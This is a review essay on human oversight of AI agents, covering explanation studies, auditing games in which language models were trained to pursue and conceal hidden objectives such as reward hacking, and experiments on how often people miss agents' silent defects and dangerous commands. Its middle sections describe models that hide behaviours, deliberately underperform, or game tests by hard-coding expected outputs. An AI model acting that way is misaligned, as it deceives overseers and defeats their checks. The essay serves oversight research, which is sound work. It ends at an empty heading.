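The experiment with coffee robots showed the clearest gain. Participants had to identify an object and what had happened to it, and only one of 16 combinations was right. People who saw the robot's expectations did better in all four scenarios, although only 27 percent of them solved the hardest, in which the researchers had removed an object the robot did not need. They took about as long as the others (3.6 minutes per scenario against 3.7), so extra checking time does not explain their better results. They also found the task less demanding.

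This result supports the idea that overseers benefit from knowing an agent's training environment. But the extra images nearly gave the answer away, because participants could look for differences between them and the real scene. An agent trained on thousands of varied jobs has no single expected scene to compare with the real one. Singh and colleagues had also trained the robots to be brittle so that one change would make them fail.

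Olson and colleagues asked participants which of two agents was flawed, so participants could not succeed just by becoming more suspicious. Their improvement is therefore better evidence of sensitivity than a rise in the number of alarms would be. After studying the generated images, 60 percent also identified what the flawed agent could not see, which nobody in that group had done from the videos alone. Only 17 percent of those shown retrieved images did so. Many retrieved images differed from the original in several irrelevant ways, and in some, the ship that the flawed agent could not see was in a different place. Fewer people in the retrieved-image group picked the right agent after the explanations than before, although the drop was not statistically significant.

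The generated images helped people find the flaw even though they usually failed to work as designed. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested the same method on the same two agents in *GANterfactual-RL*, and only 17 to 18 percent of the altered images made the agent choose the intended action. They suggest that people found the flaw because the images for the blind agent never moved its ship. An explanation can therefore help people find one fault without accurately explaining the agent's decisions. The images might not have helped people find a fault in how the agent used an object it could see.

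In the driving experiment, being able to request clips changed how people tested their ideas. One student started with a wrong theory about the car falling behind in speed, then noticed the pattern, requested clips of the suspected situation and confirmed the right answer. People in the comparison group could not choose what to watch, and three of the five abandoned the correct trigger for a vaguer one. But Amitai and colleagues did not test whether the difference in final scores was significant, and 13 people are too few to establish a difference. The scoring may also have exaggerated the comparison group's decline. At first, people earned two points for listing the right trigger among several guesses, but their final answer had to be a single guess, which could not score two.

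In ACTER, learning what the car should have done gave people no advantage over learning which action was at fault, though they did become more confident. Both groups had explanations, so this result does not mean that explanations are useless for diagnosis. ACTER's test was also harder than the coffee study's, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new crashes without seeing an explanation. The other three experiments let people examine the agent or failure they were judging. This may be why they found larger benefits, but the tasks and comparison groups differed too much to be sure.

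As in the control-panel experiment, people in all four studies knew something was wrong before they started looking, so the results don't show whether they would have noticed the fault unprompted.

### Understanding a reward without choosing the right agent

Huber and colleagues also tested whether people who understand different agents' goals can choose between the agents. They trained three agents to play Pacman with different rewards. One had the game's usual reward, which gives the most points for eating blue ghosts. Another earned points only for eating power pills, which turn the ghosts blue. The third earned one point for every step it survived.

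Each participant saw five moments from each agent's play and chose up to two objects that they thought mattered most to its strategy. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw altered images made with Olson and colleagues' method, and a third saw images from a new method that changed the agent's action as intended about half the time. The researchers analysed the answers of 81 people. The group without explanations averaged 0.8 out of three, the group with Olson and colleagues' images 1.18, and the group with the new images 1.65. The difference between 0.8 and 1.65 was significant (p = 0.001).

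Participants then chose which of two agents should play for them if they wanted a high score, and which if they wanted to survive longer. The explanations made no reliable difference to these choices. Although participants had learned more about the agents, Huber and colleagues suggest they did not know Pacman well enough to judge which strategy suited each aim. By eating blue ghosts, an aggressive agent can outscore one that survives longer, but players often assume the longer survivor will score more.

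An earlier experiment, reported in *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023), had a similar outcome. Gajcin and Dusparic trained two agents to reach and shoot a dragon on a small grid. One took longer routes to keep penalties low, and the other broke through walls to finish quickly. The 121 people in the analysis saw altered game states that would have led each agent to act differently. Either Huber and colleagues' method or a new one, which favoured states the agent could easily reach, generated these states. Participants then predicted the agents' actions in new situations without explanations.

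People who had studied the new explanations predicted 76.2 percent of actions correctly, compared with 70.9 percent for the other group, a significant difference. When choosing an agent for a user who cared only about cost or only about speed, they were right 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 58.6 percent for the other group. That difference was not significant, and both figures are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either method was better than none.

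These choices are more like deciding which agent to use than catching a failure, but overseers could have the same difficulty. An overseer who knows that the invoice agent was rewarded for passing tests still needs enough accounting knowledge to judge which untested cases could do harm.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much they had learned. In the Pacman study, participants who received no explanations were more satisfied than those who received Olson and colleagues' images, but scored lower on understanding.

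Some of the Pacman participants might have done better with reward decomposition. Huber and colleagues cite a study by Septon and others in which people shown reward bars earned about 60 percent of the possible points on a similar test of understanding. Participants in the Huber study earned about half, but the two experiments were separate. Designers must also build reward decomposition into an agent before training it, whereas they can generate altered images for an agent that already exists.

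### Teams that audited a language model

Language models make this problem harder because they can give false accounts of themselves. An auditing game tests whether people can uncover a behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) ran one with four teams. The teams knew neither the model's hidden objective nor how the researchers had trained it.

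The hidden objective was a form of reward hacking. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges but makes mistakes. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on documents describing such mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others described only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

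Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. This access seems to matter. In another auditing game, Taylor and others also found that messages alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Training data could have helped the successful teams by letting them search for explanations of odd behaviour. A team that noticed chocolate in a strange recipe could search the data for "chocolate" and find a document explaining why it was there, even with no earlier idea of how the model had learned. The data could also have given the teams a better mental model. A team that realised the model had learned to please a flawed scorer could predict other odd habits and test for them.

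The game can't separate these explanations. The three teams had access to the model's internals and its data, and their techniques included analysing its internal activity, trying to provoke revealing answers and searching the data. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have mattered. The documents described the reward model's mistakes in plain words, so a good search could have supplied most of the answer. The three teams probably finished with a better mental model, but they may not have needed one to succeed.

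Ordinary training data rarely contains a description of the fault. For example, a search of CoinRun's training levels would show where the coin always was, but only someone who knew about goal misgeneralization would see why that mattered. In such cases, search would help only people who already had a fairly good mental model.

A future game could test the two explanations separately by giving some teams a short, accurate summary of the training but no data, and others searchable data but no summary. Each model could have some habits that appear in the data and others that follow only from its general aim. If the teams with the summary were better at finding habits of the second kind, that would be good evidence that understanding had helped.

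### Later audits by AI agents

Human auditing games are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They created 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or writing code that works only on the test cases. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

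The auditor, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. With that tool, a second language model wrote many plain-text openings, and the model under investigation continued them.

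The gain came mostly from models that had learned from documents. On these, the text tool revealed the behaviour in more than 80 percent of runs, probably because continuing a text resembles the way the models had learned about it. Models that had learned from conversations were harder to audit, and when they had also received the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who knew how a model was trained could therefore choose better tools. These results also suggest that the documents in Marks and colleagues' game may have made their model easier to audit than one that had learned its objective another way.

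In one case, an auditor used recovered training data to uncover a model's hidden habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The auditor rarely found this through ordinary conversation. When a tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained.

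In other cases, the auditor had a useful clue but failed to follow it up. One model wrote code that merely reproduced the expected test results and presented it as a complete solution. A tool for analysing the model's internal activity pointed to the format of programming problems, which was directly related to the fault. But the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for stored answers. A person who already knew that coding agents can game their tests might have recognised the clue, although Sheshadri and colleagues did not test people.

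Extra information could also cause the auditor to miss faults it would otherwise have found. In some runs, it could read summaries of conversations that another auditing program, Petri, had held with the model. The summaries helped it identify models that agreed with users even when the users were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but its success with models that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Auditors that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Their overall success rate was 30.9 percent, slightly below the rate with conversation alone.

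If human overseers respond in the same way, a list of suspected faults could help them find those faults but cause them to miss others. But people and AI auditors may use information differently. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that their models, which had learned one behaviour through a short, separate stage of training, may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerge during ordinary training.

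A newer method might reduce the need to guess what to look for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how to bring out hidden behaviours by briefly retraining a model on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers while limiting how much of the model can change. The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour or use retraining examples that closely resemble it. The method worked in controlled tests, but the researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

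## How well people catch the failures of language-model agents

Participants in the experiments with game-playing agents and robots usually knew there was a fault to find. People who use a language-model agent at work must decide whether to look for one, often with little more than the finished work and the agent's own account of it. Several studies from 2026 measured how often these users catch mistakes. None measured what participants knew about the agent's training or reward, so a lack of skill or attention may explain results that look like poor understanding.

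### What developers assume about coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of them worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers did much of their oversight before an agent started: they restricted what it could delete, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work. One read every line of code afterwards, but others found this too slow and relied on some of these assumptions:

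- the agent kept to its plan;
- code that passes its tests is correct;
- a quick look at the code or the agent's summary will reveal any problems;
- it is reasonable to trust the agent on subjects the developer doesn't know.

These folk theories about agents save time, but the second fails badly in SpecBench, where all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests regardless of how good their programs were. Several developers knew that the second theory was only as reliable as the tests. One argued that if people could guarantee good tests, nobody would need to read the code. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

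Some developers also had theories about when agents fail. One had noticed that after half an hour or more, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not compare these theories with the agents' behavior or count the errors that developers missed. Counting missed errors requires an experiment in which the researchers know where the errors are.

### Code that passes its checks

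In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote one function. Participants could hand in the code only after it passed a set of automated checks. They could not see what was in the checks, but they were told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

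The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In each of two rounds, participants received one correct function, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one with a defect that failed the checks and a comment that exposed it. The order varied between participants. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

Participants readily dealt with the visible failures. They resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. The rate rose from 27.8 percent in the first round to 51.4 percent in the second, and it varied widely between tasks:

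| Task | Silent defect | Example that would expose it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Merged classes that were back to back | One class starting just as another ends | 1 of 12 |
| Build attendance lists | Left people out of their second class | One person attending two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 |
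| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a person's first request listed, not their earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in capitals and small letters | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Participants could have exposed any of these defects with a single well-chosen example. To find one, they had to think of a requirement that the automated checks might have left out, but they did not need to know how the agent worked.

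They also seldom realised that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived (79 percent), participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after they saw their first results. A company that asked for a second review only when the first reviewer felt unsure would therefore have let most of these defects through.

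The tasks were short, and the researchers had planted the defects. But longer and more realistic work may not make detection easier. According to *Coding With "Enemy"*, 94 percent of developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent during a task that took about five hours.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each of the 71 attempts got:

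| What the participant did | Attempts | Defect resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 | No |
| Made only general checks | 23 | No |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 | No |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 | No |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | No |
| Found and fixed it by testing a relevant requirement | 26 | Yes |
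| Fixed it in another way | 2 | Yes |

General checks included running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code. In the task about members' charges, these checks would not necessarily have shown that the function ignored refunds. Even a test with a cancelled charge would have missed the error. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

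Of the 43 misses, 29 happened because the participant never tested a requirement specific to the task. When participants did test one, they fixed the defect in 26 of 40 attempts. They were weakest at choosing what to check, and knowing how an agent is likely to fail should help with that.

Some participants left this choice to the agent. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. That can work, but an agent that has misread a requirement may write tests with the same mistake. One participant instead looked for what the supplied example left out. It did not mix capital and lowercase letters, so the participant tried an input that did and found the defect.

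Participants were no more likely to check beyond the required tests in the second round (91 percent) than in the first (92 percent), but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31 to 54 percent. This increase was reliable even after allowing for differences between tasks. One participant, surprised to have failed a first-round task, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Others may have improved simply because they had more practice. The researchers scored whether people fixed planted defects, so the improvement could reflect more readiness to suspect defects as well as a better ability to tell when one was present.

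### Assumptions hidden in an agent's trace

Coding tasks come with written requirements, but everyday requests often leave things out, and the agent has to fill the gaps. The user may then have to find the agent's assumptions in the trace, the record of its steps and stated reasoning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of this problem with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

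In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks at once. One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna recipes. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets, and 10 of the 12 answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

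The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this. One happened to be watching at the right moment, and the agent had asked the other about it. For the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in the state. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website has a box for residents to tick, so the agent may have taken whichever price was easier to reach.

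An assumption of this kind is hard to catch because every visible step can be correct. The agent opens the right website, reads a real price and does the arithmetic correctly. A reader who checks each step against a screenshot will find no error unless they ask which other price the agent could have used. The answer may be right for one family and wrong for another, so only the user can judge it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users' idea of a correct answer also changed as they saw what was available.

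The second study compared three summaries of finished traces. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written justification linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants caught 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the justification and 65 percent with the specification. The specification also took the longest to use, at 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others. But each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

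Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." Like the developers who treated a plan as a record of what the agent had done, these participants judged the agent's approach and not how well the agent carried it out.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps in the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the standard one for the other four. The published percentages and average ratings imply the numbers of wrong answers caught and correct answers rejected:

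| Measure | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants caught as many wrong answers as before. They caught them faster, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. They also felt more confident about the wrong answers they missed.

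The interface may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers prepared its notes by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting got a green tick. Someone who knew where the ticks came from would have had reason to discount them. One participant did distrust them, because everything ticked seemed to be presented as 100 percent certain. Participants could also look things up online, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

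### When the answer is right and the method is wrong

An agent can start with a sound plan and reach a correct answer but do something unacceptable in between. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can go wrong when it turns the goal into a plan or the plan into actions. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks.

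In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and counted as correct, but a different fly's data could have given a wrong answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

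Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher first checked a graph of the left and right legs, which should move alternately when a fly walks. If they don't, the analysis has gone wrong. But this check can miss labels that are off by one frame, because the program still runs and the graph still looks plausible. Python numbers video frames from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label to the wrong frame.

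Passi and Singh argue that overseers need a "realistic mental model" of an agent to anticipate its mistakes and decide what to review. Their cases show why this would help, since a reviewer who knew that agents take shortcuts would have a reason to look beyond the final number. But the biologists also had to know how to average data from several flies to see that the agent's steps were wrong. Passi and Singh describe a few cases from their fieldwork and don't measure how often the team caught such errors.

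People who know what a product is for can also find faults that extensive testing misses. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a single team's experience with an agent system whose 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of its silent failures. The team found these failures most productively by having a person look at the product as a user would, and it began setting aside half an hour a week for this, with no coding allowed.

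### What task skill can explain

Dissanayake and colleagues found that programming skill correlated with better detection. Beginners in Python resolved 16.7 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. Skilled programmers may be quicker to consider cases such as the boundary between two classes or readings that arrive out of order. Participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven advanced. The correlation was moderate (0.34) and only just statistically significant.

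A larger study found no such relationship. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function's result breaks a stated condition. Some researchers have proposed that developers review assertions instead of whole programs. Participants read short functions, which they could assume were correct, and judged whether assertions written by language models accurately described those functions.

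The programmers recognised 73.9 percent of correct assertions but only 49.0 percent of incorrect ones. If flagging an incorrect assertion is a hit, the hit rate is 49.0 percent and the false-alarm rate is 26.1 percent, which gives a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about 0.33. As a group, they were poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and somewhat inclined to accept assertions. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale of 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong. Neither programming experience nor Python expertise nor use of language models predicted their accuracy.

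The two studies' results may differ because they tested different skills. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could run the code, so a programmer who knew which examples to try had an advantage. In the other study, participants judged assertions, which were dense lines of logic, in an online questionnaire. Just 10 percent caught the mistake in one assertion, which appeared only if the first of two lists contained the same item twice. When ten other developers thought aloud about some of the assertions, those who judged one incorrect usually worked through an example on which it would fail. Those who used intuition were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

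Explanations did not make up for a lack of skill. Kaufman and colleagues added comments describing some of the assertions, but even accurate comments did not reliably improve people's judgements compared with no comments. Comments that left out part of an assertion led to worse judgements than accurate comments did, and made people more confident than they were with no comment. A developer who relies on an agent's summary of its code could have the same problem.

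### What attention can explain

Skill doesn't help people catch failures if they don't look. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, tested this with permission prompts, where a user must approve a command before the agent runs it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares users' decisions with those of auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment.

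A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and both allowed the remaining 110.

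The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this decline approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and it resembles the complacency of people who supervise reliable machines. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. They evidently give plans more thought, although many of the rejected plans may have been unwanted rather than dangerous.

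These figures could mean that the testers didn't read the prompts or that they didn't recognise the dangerous commands. Someone who read only 15 percent of the prompts but recognised nine in ten dangerous commands would catch about the same share as the testers did. Not reading seems the more likely explanation, since the commands were clearly dangerous. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because they had no projects of their own at risk and each saw only one dangerous command.

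The trial is also limited as evidence for auto mode because Anthropic was testing its own product and its announcement gives no false-alarm rate. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

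A recent failure may briefly restore people's attention. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure. When a correctly completed task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The researchers suggest that the failure made people more careful but that the effect faded after a single success. In their earlier interviews, one person had described a similar effect after an AI system cited a nonexistent article.

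This result is fragile because the 11 tasks came from only six people. The fading effect of the visible failure also can't explain all of it. Participants resolved about 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so the rate should have returned to about that level if the effect had merely worn off. Either the correct task made people less careful than they had been at the start, or the 9.1 percent rate is partly due to chance. If the pattern is real, overseers will be most alert just after failures that the tests have already caught, and least alert during long runs of good work, when a silent failure is easiest to miss.

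Time spent on a task is another sign of attention, but it is hard to interpret. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study had nothing to fix but also took longer when they spotted an incorrect assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted one (97 seconds). Careful reading probably helps people catch errors, although they may also have spent time confirming a suspicion they already had.

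People's own reports of their checking have a similar weakness. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher out of 5 on the task where they succeeded. But they gave the ratings afterwards, when finding a defect could have convinced them that they had been thorough. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successes from failures.

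### What knowledge of the agent can explain

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who often gave AI tools complex jobs resolved no more silent defects than those who rarely did. But experience is a poor measure of knowledge, so this result doesn't show that knowledge of agents is useless. The Facebook users who had never noticed the filter, for example, had used the site for as long as the users who had noticed it.

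The instructions told all the participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they still often acted as if passing the checks were enough. One ran their test cases and the required checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." The participants' knowledge seems to have been inert, like that of the pilots who understood the autothrottle but forgot to disconnect it. Telling overseers that an agent was rewarded for passing tests could fail in the same way unless they also learn which checks to make as a result.

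The experiments with planted faults could not have shown much benefit from knowing an agent's training. Dissanayake and colleagues chose to make a function ignore refunds, and in Anthropic's trial a dangerous command replaced Claude's actual request. Neither fault followed from a reward or a training task, so even someone who understood the agent's training perfectly would not have known where to look. Knowing about the training could only have made people more suspicious in general, which might have been enough to make more of the testers read the prompts.

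Some of the mistakes Magentic-UI made followed a pattern. For example, it sometimes estimates prices it can't find, and a user who knew this could have looked for the source of the youth price first. Several participants in the first study expected to learn such patterns with practice and then focus their checking where the agent was weak. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not test whether they would. Researchers could find out by telling half the participants about the estimated prices and seeing whether they catch more of those errors than the other half, but no more of the unrelated ones.

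## When more understanding leads to less checking

In some experiments, people who learned more about how a system worked corrected fewer of its mistakes. They may have checked less, but most of the researchers measured only the mistakes that went uncorrected, so other explanations are possible.

### A writing assistant with planted errors

For their cover-letter study, Rismani and colleagues chose people who knew little about AI writing tools and randomly assigned 24 to each of two videos. The functional video lasted about four minutes and covered how to use the assistant. The structural video lasted about nine minutes and also covered how the assistant worked. It explained that a language model writes the suggestions, that a filter removes some of them, and that the user's text and instructions affect what the model writes next.

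Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Each time they pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the letter. The researchers had programmed it to put one spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

A quiz before the task confirmed that people had learned more from the structural video. For example, 79 percent of those who watched it knew that the assistant filtered its suggestions, compared with 21 percent of the functional group. Yet the grammar checker Grammarly suggested more corrections per word for the structural group's letters, by 0.67 standard deviations. The researchers had expected that group to accept fewer flawed suggestions and write more correct letters.

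| Measure | Functional video | Structural video | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score, out of seven | 5.2 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Accepted suggestions that were flawed | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.08 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.015 |

If participants had accepted suggestions at random, about 40 percent of the ones they accepted would have been flawed. The share was much lower in both groups, so both were avoiding some flawed suggestions. The structural group did not reliably accept more suggestions overall, so a general shift in its criterion for accepting them is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

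The result is fragile. With 48 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in corrections runs from about 0.09 to 1.25 standard deviations, so the true effect could be very small. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons. Sixteen people in the functional group were native English speakers, compared with ten in the structural group. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in flawed suggestions per word was no longer significant (p = 0.07). They did not report the same adjustment for the errors in the finished letters.

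An earlier pilot with eight people had the opposite result. Flawed suggestions made up 11 percent of those the structural group accepted and 22 percent of those the functional group accepted. Eight people are too few to establish anything, but the reversal is another reason to wait for a larger study before relying on the main result.

The structural video was also five minutes longer, so it may have tired people. Five of the 24 who watched it missed the quiz question on whether the assistant relied on AI, while everyone in the functional group got it right. Rismani and colleagues think the five misread the question, which contained a negative, and that the video's length may have contributed.

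Finally, the video did not cover when the assistant fails. That omission could explain why the structural group did no better than the functional group, but not why it did worse.

### A price model that people could see through

Much larger experiments found a similar pattern. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, most of them with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw a "clear" model, which displayed its formula, and others saw a "black box", which displayed only its prediction. The simpler version of the model used two features:

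price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A second version used six more features but made very similar predictions. For ordinary apartments, everyone with a model saw the same rounded predictions, so differences between those groups could come only from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then estimated the prices of 12 new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, so by that measure they understood it best. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although most would have done better by copying the model.

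The last two apartments exposed a weakness in the model, which valued bathrooms without considering how many bedrooms there were. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the formula gives

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

The two extra bathrooms account for $700,000 of this. People who saw a clear model stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw a black box. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. For this apartment, people who saw a clear model did not stay reliably closer to the prediction, but their estimates were further from the real price than those of people who saw a black box.

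Three more experiments varied the task. These are the results for the apartment with three bathrooms:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people correct a clear model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original task | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No reliable difference (p = 0.85) |
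| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms | No reliable difference (p = 0.996) |

In the Pacman study, explanations improved people's understanding of the agents but did not help them choose between the agents. Here, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting a large error. This is much stronger evidence than the cover letter study because there were so many participants and the result was successfully repeated twice. However, all four experiments used one simple model and one kind of task, and the participants were online workers, not professional property valuers.

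### The illusion of explanatory depth

People who learn a little about how something works may think they understand it better than they do. In an experiment described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked participants to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

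People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One explanation is that people mistake a functional mental model for a structural one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks how it works. They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. When people judge their own understanding, they may similarly count knowing how to use a device as knowing its mechanism.

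Videos may encourage the illusion. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reviews research suggesting that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they believe it comes from an authority. Participants in the cover-letter study got their explanation of a language model from university researchers, and at nine minutes it was necessarily shallow.

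The structural group may therefore have felt that they knew the assistant well and did not need to read every suggestion closely. But Rismani and colleagues did not ask participants how well they thought they understood it, so the study can't show whether the structural group had the illusion. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research by Chromik and others that found the illusion among people who had seen explanations of an AI system. That research shows the illusion can occur with AI, but not that it makes people miss errors.

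Researchers could test this by asking half the participants to write down how the assistant works before they use it. If the illusion causes missed errors, those participants should become less sure of their understanding and accept fewer flawed suggestions.

### Confidence among people who say they understand AI

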